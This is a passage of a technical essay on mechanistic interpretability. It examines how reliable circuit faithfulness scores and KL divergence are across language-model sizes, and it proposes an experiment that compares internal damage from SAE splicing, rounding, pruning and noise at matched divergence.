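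Other results in the study are better evidence that the difference is real. The same transcoders revealed a circuit for updating facts in the smallest model, so they weren't useless there. The largest model also used the version with fewer active features, and its circuit for extracting facts was easy to detect. Mao and colleagues found the same order in two Gemma 3 models, using transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, Google's 2025 successor to Gemma Scope. Deleting the main features for extracting facts had an effect of 0.06 in the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.29 in the one with 4 billion. But when they switched to a memory system that requires keywords and tags instead of sentences, even the smallest Qwen3 model had a detectable circuit for extraction. The smallest model may therefore lack a circuit for one format, rather than the ability to extract facts. Retraining its transcoders with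 32 features per dimension, as in the largest model, would test whether the dictionary causes the rest of the difference.

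## Circuit scores and circuit structure across model sizes

Output scores matter even more in circuit research than in work on SAEs, because researchers often use the score to decide which circuit to publish. They search for a small set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour and stop when the score is good enough. If a circuit with a given score captures less of the mechanism in a large model than in GPT-2, their account of the large model will be less complete than it looks.

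### How a circuit gets its score

To score a circuit, researchers first represent the model as a graph. Each node is an attention head or an MLP, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. A circuit is a subset of these edges. Researchers then run the model on a prompt and ablate each edge outside the circuit, replacing its signal with one from another prompt (the donor), an average, or zero.

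The kept components still compute, but some of their inputs have been replaced. Suppose a neuron fires when its inputs add up to more than 2.2. On the original prompt it gets 2.0 from an edge in the circuit and 0.5 from one outside it, so it fires. It still fires if the outside signal is replaced with its average of 0.4, but not if it is replaced with zero or a donor signal of −0.3. The same circuit can therefore give different outputs, depending on the replacement.

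The last step compares the circuit's output with the full model's, often by KL divergence. Many researchers instead use a normalised score, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. If the right name leads by 4 in the full model, trails by 4 when every edge is replaced, and leads by 2.4 in the circuit, the normalised score is (2.4 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.8.

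### When the worse match gets the better score

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether KL divergence picks the better of two circuits with the same number of edges. The four tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, completing a span of years, forming an acronym, and completing the documentation of a Python function. They ran the first three on GPT-2 small and the last on a four-layer model.

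Geng and colleagues used four search methods to find circuits. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. EAP estimates each edge's effect from gradients, EAP-IG averages those gradients over several points between two prompts, and Edge-SP uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep. They ran each method 30 times per task and compared the distinct circuits it found.

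They counted the better circuit in each pair as the one that gave the full model's answer more often on 100 new prompts, each run with three donors. For the years task, they counted valid later years instead. The table shows how often the worse circuit had the better KL score. The last column gives the average gap in agreement for the misranked pairs under donor replacement.

| Search method | Misranked, donor | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Average gap, donor (percentage points) |
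|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 |

A score unrelated to agreement would misrank about half of the pairs, or fewer if there were many ties. KL divergence did much better with donor replacement, but only slightly better with zeros. Switching to another score didn't help. With donor replacement, KL misranked 18% of all pairs, the lead in score misranked 16%, and a similar measure based on probabilities misranked 18%.

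The donor results look less serious given the size of the gaps. On most tasks, one percentage point is three answers out of 300, and two circuits that close could easily swap ranks on another set of prompts. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap for these rates, so some misrankings are probably sampling noise.

Some misrankings are also probably not mistakes. Suppose one circuit lowers the probability of the right answer from 95% to 60% on every prompt. It never changes an answer, but its KL divergence is 0.33 nats. Another circuit matches the model on all but two of 100 prompts, where the probability of the right answer falls from 51% to 49%. This changes two answers but produces almost no divergence. Geng and colleagues would call the second circuit worse, even though it is the closer copy of the model.

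Geng and colleagues' standard of "better" is itself a measure of output after donor replacement. When the ablation uses donors, the study therefore compares two summaries of the same kind of output. When it uses means or zeros, the study also compares two kinds of ablation, which accounts for some of the extra disagreement. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism, so these rates are only indirect evidence about mechanisms.

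More direct evidence comes from ten small models in InterpBench, a benchmark whose models have known circuits. Geng and colleagues swapped some edges of each known circuit for others and compared the original with the altered copies. In one model, KL with zero replacement misranked 72% of these comparisons, by an average of 61 percentage points. The known circuit matched the full model on 99.9% of answers, so the altered copies must have been worse in nearly all of these cases. With donor replacement, KL misranked only 1.1% of the comparisons in that model, by an average of 0.07 points. Across all ten models, the error rate with donor replacement was at most 9.3%, and the average gap never exceeded 0.34 points. KL therefore rarely made large errors with donor replacement in these models, but it could make very large ones with zero replacement.

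Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, which can suit one circuit better than another. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs with gaps of at least half a point and restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded edges, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection put the two circuits in the right order, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. Sixty pairs needed only the lowest level of restoration, typically of the excluded inputs to a single component.

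The circuits themselves didn't change, so this shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. The figure of 96 is less impressive than it sounds, because a reversal could easily occur by chance in 50 attempts. If each selection had an independent 6% chance of reversing the order, at least one of 50 would do so about 95% of the time. Running the same search on pairs that KL had ranked correctly would show how easily restoration reverses a ranking, whether or not the ranking is correct.

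### Ablation, averaging and search settings

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already reported that faithfulness scores depend on the type of ablation. Geng and colleagues' results show that no type is always the worst. When they compared the published name-completion circuit with altered copies, mean ablation misranked 34% of the pairs and zero ablation misranked 4%. For the years circuit, mean ablation misranked 2% and zero ablation 56%. A researcher therefore can't correct for the choice of ablation with one fixed adjustment, even within GPT-2 small.

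The normalised score is also unreliable on prompts where replacing every edge barely changes the full model's preference, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Suppose the full model's effect is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while a circuit's effects are 3.6 and −0.4. The scores are 0.9 and −4, and their average of −1.55 is lower than the 0 that a circuit with no effect would score. Adding up the effects before dividing gives 3.2/4.1, or 0.78. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes these two ways of averaging and concludes that very poor scores on prompts with small effects are an artefact of the metric rather than a major defect in the circuit.

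This could distort a comparison between models, because the size of the effect depends on the model as well as the prompt. If the large model has a weak preference on a task, its score could be very unstable even if its circuit were as complete as the small model's. Reporting the denominator would reveal the problem.

Searches can also return very different circuits with the same score. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On average across models and tasks, two circuits shared 56% of the edges found in either one.

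Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On the years task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one setting produced a circuit with 28 edges and another produced one with 10. The first disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts and the second on 20%, yet the circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). The same group had found this non-uniqueness in toy networks, and here it appeared in a language model with a billion parameters. The small difference in error gives almost no basis for choosing between the two circuits.

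Méloux and colleagues found that circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and they conclude that reliable circuits are much harder to identify in more capable models. The evidence for an effect of size is weak because the models come from two families and some of the Llama searches failed. On name completion, the instruction-tuned Llama model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour can vary for reasons unrelated to how the model produces it.

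### Similar algorithms at different sizes

The best-known comparison across sizes is more encouraging. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models were trained on the same data in the same order, with checkpoints saved throughout training. The tasks were name completion, spans of years, gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement. For each task and checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the full model's performance.

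Tigges and colleagues then examined the name-completion algorithm in the models from 160 million parameters up. In its three steps, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from that name, and a last group raises the score of the remaining name or lowers that of the repeated one. To see how much each step relied on the expected heads, they cut the connection from those heads and divided the effect by the effect of cutting off every component that could feed the same step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the total effect, and for more than 70% in the last step, at every size they tested.

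Models that differed in size by a factor of 17 solved the task with the same broad method, but the details varied. The larger models had one type of head that detects repeated names, which the 160-million-parameter model lacked. Heads that lower the score of repeated words helped with the task in Pythia but hurt it in GPT-2 small. When the share is 60% in two models, the remaining 40% might also work differently in each.

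The algorithm also stayed the same when the components that carried it out changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head that copied names suddenly stopped copying them after 30 billion tokens of training, and other heads took over. Performance and the measured shares of the three steps stayed steady. An output score would not have shown the change of components, though a description of the algorithm would have remained correct.

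These results don't establish that an 80% score means the same thing at each model size. Suppose a small and a large model both use all three steps of the algorithm. A circuit in the small model may need all three to reach 80%, while redundant routes in the large model might let a circuit reach 80% without the first. The two circuits would then have the same score, but only the small model's would include the whole algorithm. Tigges and colleagues measured the three steps in the whole model, so the shares they report don't show how much of the algorithm each 80% circuit contained.

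The circuits did tend to have more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for both name completion and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the years result is significant. The averages also include early checkpoints, when the models couldn't yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little.

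A circuit can have more components in a larger model and still make up a smaller share of it. Pythia-70M has 54 attention heads and MLPs, and Pythia-1.4B has 408. A circuit with 27 components in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one would go from half of the total to about a quarter.

### The same score and the share of edges

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report that share for five Pythia models on a simple copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, the model should continue with D. They ran ACDC on common words, rare words, two groups in between, and a mixture. They ran each search three times, producing 75 circuits in total. For each model, the table shows the circuit they used to set the search threshold. The numbers of edges kept are calculated from the shares.

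| Model | Edges in the graph | Edges kept | Share kept | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 440 | 32.9% | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 1,400 | 12.2% | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 3,500 | 4.3% | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 940 | 9.4% | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2,100 | 2.6% | 0.50 |

The divergence doubles from the smallest model to the largest, so the fall in the share of edges from 33% to 2.6% doesn't compare circuits with equal scores. But two pairs of models show that circuits with about the same score can contain quite different shares of their models' edges. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M have almost the same divergence. The larger model's circuit contains 2.5 times as many edges, but its share of the model's edges is only about a third as large. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B differ in much the same way.

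The shape of the graph explains much of this. Pythia-1B has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M, so its graph is about the size of Pythia-160M's, and its circuit keeps about the same share of edges. The exact numbers also depend heavily on the threshold. Moving it one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, as much as edge counts differ within these pairs. The table is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of model size itself, though it is good evidence that the share of edges is a poor unit for comparing models.

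This study, too, found a similar mechanism across model sizes, although the share of edges at a given score varied. Copying relies on heads that look at the previous word and on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current sequence and copy what followed. In every model above 70 million parameters, heads with the induction pattern were concentrated among those whose edges appeared in circuits for all the word groups. The smallest model could do the task only 30% to 67% of the time.

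Repeated searches for the same group of words found less similar circuits in larger models. The overlap between two circuits fell from 0.80 in Pythia-70M to 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B, yet each circuit did about as well on the data from another search as on its own. A single circuit diagram from the largest model is therefore less reliable for predicting which edges another search would find, but the output score does not show this.

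How researchers run a circuit also affects its accuracy more in larger models. A common shortcut keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if even one of them belongs to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied this shortcut to the edges that appeared for every group of words. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B, from about 12% to 97%. Components in the larger model have many more outgoing edges, so the shortcut probably restores much more of the original model. A circuit that scores well this way can therefore be missing more edges in Pythia-1.4B than in Pythia-70M.

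Zero replacement caused the opposite problem, making larger models' circuits look worthless. It cut accuracy to near chance in the models with at least 410 million parameters, even for circuits that worked well with donor signals. Comparisons of scores between sizes must use the same edges, the same replacement and the same rule for keeping edges. Even then, the replacement may disrupt one model more than another.

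The study offers one rough check on whether circuits with similar output scores preserve the geometry of representations equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues used CKA to compare the residual stream of each model restricted to its circuit with that of the full model. The median CKA was at least 0.98 in the models up to Pythia-1B, but the reported lower limit falls to 0.93 when Pythia-1.4B is included. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B had nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger model's geometry may have changed more despite a similar output score. This is weak evidence at most, because it rests on two models, one task and only lower limits for CKA.

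### Circuits in larger models

The largest model in this line of work is the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examines how it selects the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and other standard techniques worked at that size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that determine the letter. Lieberum and colleagues could partly explain some of the heads as tracking an option's position in the list, but this explanation held less well when they replaced the usual labels with random letters. They didn't apply the same score to smaller models, so the study can't show how the score's meaning changes with model size.

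A later paper, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), does apply one rule to small and larger models. It looks for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85% in GPT-2 small and in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Fixing the score is the right way to find out whether circuits keep the same share or kind of components. But the four models come from four families, so a difference between them might not be due to size.

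Rai and colleagues instead fixed the share of edges, keeping the top 5% in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their results show that a circuit can score well without isolating one mechanism, so someone who saw only the scores might mistake two mechanisms for one. In the Llama model, they searched for a circuit for addition and another for remembering which object is in which box. Each failed on the other task, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of both tasks then produced a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on boxes, above the box circuit's 0.60. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both.

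The same effect appeared in GPT-2 small, so it isn't limited to large models. But a fixed percentage of edges leaves far more room for it in large models. Rai and colleagues roughly estimate that GPT-2's graph has on the order of 10,000 edges and Llama's a million, so 5% is about 500 edges in GPT-2 and 50,000 in Llama.

Mixtures can also occur within a single task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject of each task and tested whether a circuit found on one version still worked on another. They tested all three models on two of the tasks, name completion and continuing a repeated sequence, with ten pairs of versions in each. Circuits worked in both directions for three pairs in GPT-2 small, four in Llama and five in Qwen. The larger models showed no sign of using more varied mechanisms on these simple tasks. Because GPT-2 can do both tasks, the results don't show whether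 the same is true of abilities that only the larger models have.

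## An experiment that would answer the question

Comparing Pythia-70M with Gemma-2-2B couldn't show whether a nat corresponds to the same damage at every model size, because the models also differed in family, SAE and layer. A decisive experiment would measure damage curves for many sizes of one family, then check whether the pattern holds in open-weight models of GPT-4's class. The design below is an original proposal combining published methods, and its numerical examples are estimates, not results.

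Barez and colleagues suggest looking for a theoretical limit on how much a substitute's internal computation can differ from the original's at a given reconstruction quality. Damage curves would show how much the two differ in practice.

### Choosing the models

Pythia is the natural starting point because its ten sizes share the same training data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists models trained from ten random seeds at each Pythia size up to 410 million parameters, and from five seeds at each of two GPT-2 sizes. For larger models, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses the Delphi family, which has three seeds at each of eleven sizes.

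| Family | Sizes | Seeds per size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 10 up to 410M | Same data at every size |
| Delphi | 447M to 9.7B | 3 | Seed spread in larger models |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 1 | Published SAEs at every size |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 1 | Reaches GPT-4's class |

The experiment needs both Pythia and Delphi because training length affects how well a model withstands rounding. Every Pythia model trained on the same text, so the smallest had about 20,000 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 25. Delphi models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. A trend that appeared in both families would be hard to attribute to training length.

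Since 2024, open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 have had published benchmark results comparable to GPT-4's or better, and stronger open models have followed. Llama is easier to study because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Barez and colleagues point out that patching one layer of such a model may change which experts later layers select, so it is hard to separate the patch's own effect from the effect of the rerouting. The rerouting could also serve as a measure of internal damage, since the share of tokens that still go to the same experts can be measured without an SAE.

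Published SAEs and transcoders mostly cover smaller models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists SAEs for Gemma 3 at all five sizes, but for Llama 3.1 only at 8 billion parameters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses transcoders for Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion parameters and for Qwen3 up to 14 billion. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) adds SAEs for several Qwen models, including mixture-of-experts ones. Fewer are available for models of GPT-4's class, although the interpretability company Goodfire released SAEs in 2025 for DeepSeek-R1, which is built on DeepSeek-V3. For Llama 3.1 405B, researchers would probably have to train their own.

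### Setting every change to the same divergence

The experiment would apply four kinds of change to each model, and each needs a dial that researchers can turn until the KL divergence reaches 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 nats per token:

- **Spliced reconstructions.** Replace the activation $h$ with $h + t(\hat h - h)$, where $\hat h$ is the SAE's output and $t$ sets the strength.
- **Rounding.** Vary the number of steps in the rounding grid. It doesn't have to be a power of two, so a grid can have 90 steps instead of 64 or 128.
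- **Pruning.** Vary the share of weights removed, as Duan did to match perplexity.
- **Random noise.** Add noise that varies in the same directions as real activations, and vary its length.

For small changes, divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength. If a full splice causes 0.09 nats, causing 0.01 would need $t$ of about one third, so a few tries should be enough to reach each target. The number of tokens matters more than the number of tries. If per-token divergence has a standard deviation five times its mean, an estimate within about 1% takes (5/0.01)², or 250,000 tokens.

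The second set of runs would match compute equivalents instead. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate a floor of 0.317 nats per byte on recent web text, and their results imply losses of 0.890 for Pythia-14M and 0.488 for Pythia-12B. With the illustrative exponent of 0.15, the conversion formula gives these targets:

| Compute equivalent | Rise in reducible loss | Delta loss per token, Pythia-14M | Delta loss per token, Pythia-12B |
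|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6% | 0.043 | 0.013 |
| 75% | 4.4% | 0.119 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 11.0% | 0.295 | 0.088 |

The small model can lose 3.35 times as many nats for the same compute equivalent. This ratio doesn't depend on the exponent and stays between 2.8 and 3.6 across Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' range for the floor (0.260 to 0.334). The formula assumes that developers divided compute well between parameters and data. Pythia's developers didn't, so it would be useful to check the formula against real training curves. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses checkpoints from the middle of training for Pythia and for OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

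Poor calibration may cause part of a rise in loss, and a compute equivalent would count that part as lost training. To measure it, researchers can divide all the changed model's scores by one number, chosen to minimise its loss, and see how much of the rise disappears. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that corrections of this kind improved the loss of 45 unmodified models by less than 0.34%, so any large improvement would reflect miscalibration caused by the change.

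### Measuring the damage

For geometry, researchers would compute CKA at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth, and report all three values. They should leave out the first token of each text, because its very large activations can dominate the score.

The experiment would use Duan's survival test for features. For spliced reconstructions, it must measure the damage with an SAE at a later layer than the SAE that causes it, because otherwise the test would mostly measure how an SAE responds to its own output.

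Circuits need a measure that doesn't depend on choosing one circuit among many. One option is to patch every attention head in turn with its value from a donor prompt, and record how far the right answer's lead shifts. Let $e_i$ be head $i$'s share of the total shift, ignoring signs, in the original model, and $e'_i$ its share in the changed one. Then

$$\text{circuit damage} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |e_i - e'_i|$$

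is 0 if the same heads do the same share of the work, and 1 if entirely different heads do it. Errors in estimating the shares would add up over more heads in a larger model. Comparing two halves of the prompts on the unchanged model shows how large that error is. Donor values are the best choice for the patches, since Geng and colleagues found that KL misranked altered circuits far less often with donors than with zeros.

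### What each position predicts

Let $D_N(k)$ be the damage in a model of size $N$ at a divergence of $k$ nats, and $r_N$ its reducible loss. All three positions fit into one equation:

$$D_N(k) = G\!\left(\frac{k}{r_N^{\lambda}}\right)$$

Here $G$ is a single rising curve for all sizes, and $\lambda$ says how strongly the meaning of a nat depends on reducible loss. If $\lambda$ is 0, the curves coincide in nats, as they must for anyone who takes divergence at face value and also wants it to measure internal damage. If $\lambda$ is 1, they coincide after conversion to training compute. (The conversion strictly uses delta loss, so researchers should repeat the fit with delta loss in place of $k$.)

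Suppose Pythia-14M loses 6% of its features at 0.03 nats and 20% at 0.1 nats. Pythia-12B should then lose 6% at 0.03 nats if $\lambda$ is 0, and about 20% if $\lambda$ is 1.

If outputs don't determine the internals, no value of $\lambda$ should work for every kind of change. At equal divergence, a spliced SAE might do much more damage than rounding in one model and much less in another. The output-trained SAEs of Braun and colleagues would be a good positive control, because they cause large errors in later layers at an ordinary delta loss. A measure that can't distinguish them from standard SAEs isn't sensitive enough for this experiment.

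A value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 might also have a natural meaning. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how far the predictions of models trained from different seeds diverge from their pooled prediction, and found that this disagreement shrinks more slowly with size than reducible loss does. In Delphi, disagreement falls as $N^{-0.200}$ and reducible loss as $N^{-0.313}$, so disagreement is proportional to $r_N^{0.64}$. The exponent is between 0.62 and 0.72 in Pythia and DataDecide, another family with several seeds, and 0.50 in small byte-level models that they trained themselves. If $\lambda$ were between about 0.5 and 0.7, the right unit would be a fraction of the difference that retraining with a new seed makes, rather than the nat or training compute.

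### The decision rule

Models of the same size differ from one another because of their random seeds, and that variation sets the noise floor. Researchers would measure damage separately in every seed, each against its own unchanged original. They would then fit $G$ and $\lambda$ for each kind of change and each sense of structure, and resample the seeds to get a 95% interval for $\lambda$. The rule, fixed before the experiment, could be:

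| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The curves overlap, and the interval contains 0 but not 1 | Nats are comparable across sizes |
| The curves overlap, and the interval contains 1 but not 0 | Compute equivalents are comparable |
| The curves overlap, and the interval contains neither | Another conversion is needed |
| The interval contains both 0 and 1 | The experiment was too small to decide |
| No $\lambda$ makes the curves overlap, or $\lambda$ differs by kind of change | No single conversion works |

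"Overlap" means that the gaps remaining between model sizes after fitting are no larger than the gaps between seeds of one size. Each conclusion applies only to the definition of structure used to reach it, so geometry could be comparable in nats even if features were not.

Delphi should be large enough for the test. If damage is proportional to divergence, and its standard deviation across seeds of the same model size is 10% of the mean, Delphi's 33 models would be enough to estimate $\lambda$ to within about ±0.13. That would distinguish between 0, 0.64 and 1. If the standard deviation were 30%, the margin would grow to ±0.4, which would still distinguish 0 from 1, but not always either of them from a value in between.

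No comparable set of seeds exists for models of GPT-4's class. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) concedes that most models lack alternative seeds, but argues that this makes the question no less important. A developer could save money by branching, which means continuing one partly trained model several times with the remaining data in different orders. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' small byte-level models, branches that split halfway through training disagreed about 37% as much as independent seeds did. Dividing the disagreement between branches by 0.37 would therefore give a rough estimate of the full disagreement in outputs. It is unknown whether the spread in internal damage shrinks by the same factor.

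### Instruments that change with the model

If features survive less often in a larger model, the cause may be the SAE rather than the model. Gemma 3's SAEs come with about 16,000 or 262,000 features at every model size, so the number of features per dimension falls as the model grows. With the larger dictionary, it falls from 410 in the smallest model to 49 in the largest. The Qwen3 transcoders that Mao and colleagues used have the same problem. Using the smaller dictionary for the smallest Gemma model lowers its ratio to 26, which is closer to 49, but then the dictionaries differ sixteenfold in size. No choice of these dictionaries keeps both size and features per dimension equal across models.

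Researchers can at least find out how much the choice of SAE matters by measuring one damaged model with every available SAE and comparing the results. Gemma 3's SAEs come in two sizes and up to three levels of sparsity. If survival in the 27-billion-parameter model ranged from 40% to 70% depending on the SAE, a 15-point difference between two models would mean little. Researchers should also compare features with similar peak activations, because survival depended strongly on peak activation in Duan's tests.

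Measures that need no SAE, such as CKA and, at the last layer, the logit distance, avoid most of the problem. For individual units, researchers could apply Duan's survival test to the MLP's own neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is less likely than a good feature to be a meaningful unit. But neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

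Untrained models provide a further control. Researchers would give a copy of each model random weights, train an SAE on it with the same recipe, and damage the copy in the same way. They can't match the KL divergence here, because an untrained model gives every token nearly the same probability and its output hardly responds to the damage. Instead, they would match the length of the change relative to the activation in both the trained and untrained models. If survival fell by 25 points from the smallest trained model to the largest, and by 10 points across the untrained copies, at least part of the 25-point fall would probably come from the SAEs or the wider activations rather than from learned structure.

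### Planting the same mechanism at every size

The best way to solve the instrument problem is to know the mechanism in advance. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits they had chosen. They started from a simple algorithm and assigned each of its steps to particular components of the network. During training, they took the value of a circuit component from the run on one input, inserted it into the run on another, and rewarded the network for changing its answer exactly as the algorithm would. They also swapped the values of components outside the circuit and penalised the network if its answer changed.

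The same swaps would directly measure the damage from rounding. Before rounding, the network responds to every swap as the algorithm predicts. If it does so for 80% of the swaps afterwards, it has lost a fifth of the mechanism's behaviour under intervention, and that figure can be compared across networks of any size. The network's outputs on ordinary inputs might not reveal the damage, because a damaged network can still produce correct answers in a different way.

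InterpBench's models are too small to answer the question. Its name-completion model has six layers and a width of 64, or about 300,000 parameters without embeddings, compared with 85 million in GPT-2 small. Training usually took between one and eight hours on one GPU, so somewhat larger versions look feasible. But each of these models performs only one task, and nobody knows how well the method would work on a network that must also remain a good language model.

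The guarantee also covers only the kind of intervention used in training. In one of the 16 main models, swapping components outside the circuit had no effect, but setting a typical one of those components to zero changed 75% of the outputs. Pruning is closer to zeroing than to swapping, so researchers would have to check that the planted circuit still accounts for the output under each kind of intervention.

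Other studies have planted known structure in larger models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters) and a Qwen2.5 model (7 billion). Each pathway is inactive on every ordinary test prompt and turns on only when an intervention pushes the model outside its usual range. By switching the pathways off, they could tell whether an intervention had produced the right answer through them.

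The pathways can show whether an instrument works equally well at every model size, but not how much of a working mechanism survives rounding, because they are inactive in normal use. One of Liu and Chen's detectors limits later neurons to their usual range and checks how much the answer's lead shrinks. The next table gives its scores on the pathways that were hardest to detect, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

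| Task | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The detector got worse with model size on one task but not on the other. The GPT-2 figures are uncertain because they come from only two or three sets of pathways, but a researcher who calibrated the detector on verbs in GPT-2 would have trusted it too much in Pythia.

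In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules instead of circuits. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, of which between one and four mattered. Repeating this at other sizes would be simple, but the training fixes only the model's decisions and leaves open how it computes them. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods improved an investigator's accuracy at predicting new decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably help. If these two tools can't reliably find an intact rule, they are unlikely to show whether rounding has damaged it.

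### What outsiders can do now

Only OpenAI could run this whole experiment on GPT-4, and its researchers have already trained SAEs on the model. Outsiders can compare GPT-4's answers with another model's, but they can't round its weights, insert a reconstruction or record an activation. They can't fully measure output divergence either, because the API provides at most the probabilities of a few top tokens. They have to infer the answer from open models, whose training and architecture may differ from GPT-4's in unknown ways.

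The part without SAEs would take about six hours on one GPU running at 10¹⁴ operations per second. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the 33 Delphi models have 78 billion parameters in total. Testing rounding, pruning and noise at three divergences, with six tries to reach each, takes 54 passes through each model over 250,000 tokens, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations in total. CKA and neuron survival can use the same passes. These runs alone could show that nats aren't comparable between models of 0.4 and 10 billion parameters.

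The same runs on Llama 3.1 405B would take about 30 GPU-hours, spread over at least 11 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, because the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes. Llama's three sizes have no alternative seeds, so researchers would have to use the noise floor from Delphi. Patching every head would take more compute, since the largest Llama has about 16,000 of them, though gradient estimates could narrow the list. Gemma 3's published SAEs would extend the feature measurements to 27 billion parameters without new training. Training SAEs for the largest models and planting circuits in working language models would take the most resources. These steps would be worthwhile mainly if the less demanding measurements gave conflicting results, or if the answer for geometry and neurons looked unlikely to hold for features and circuits.
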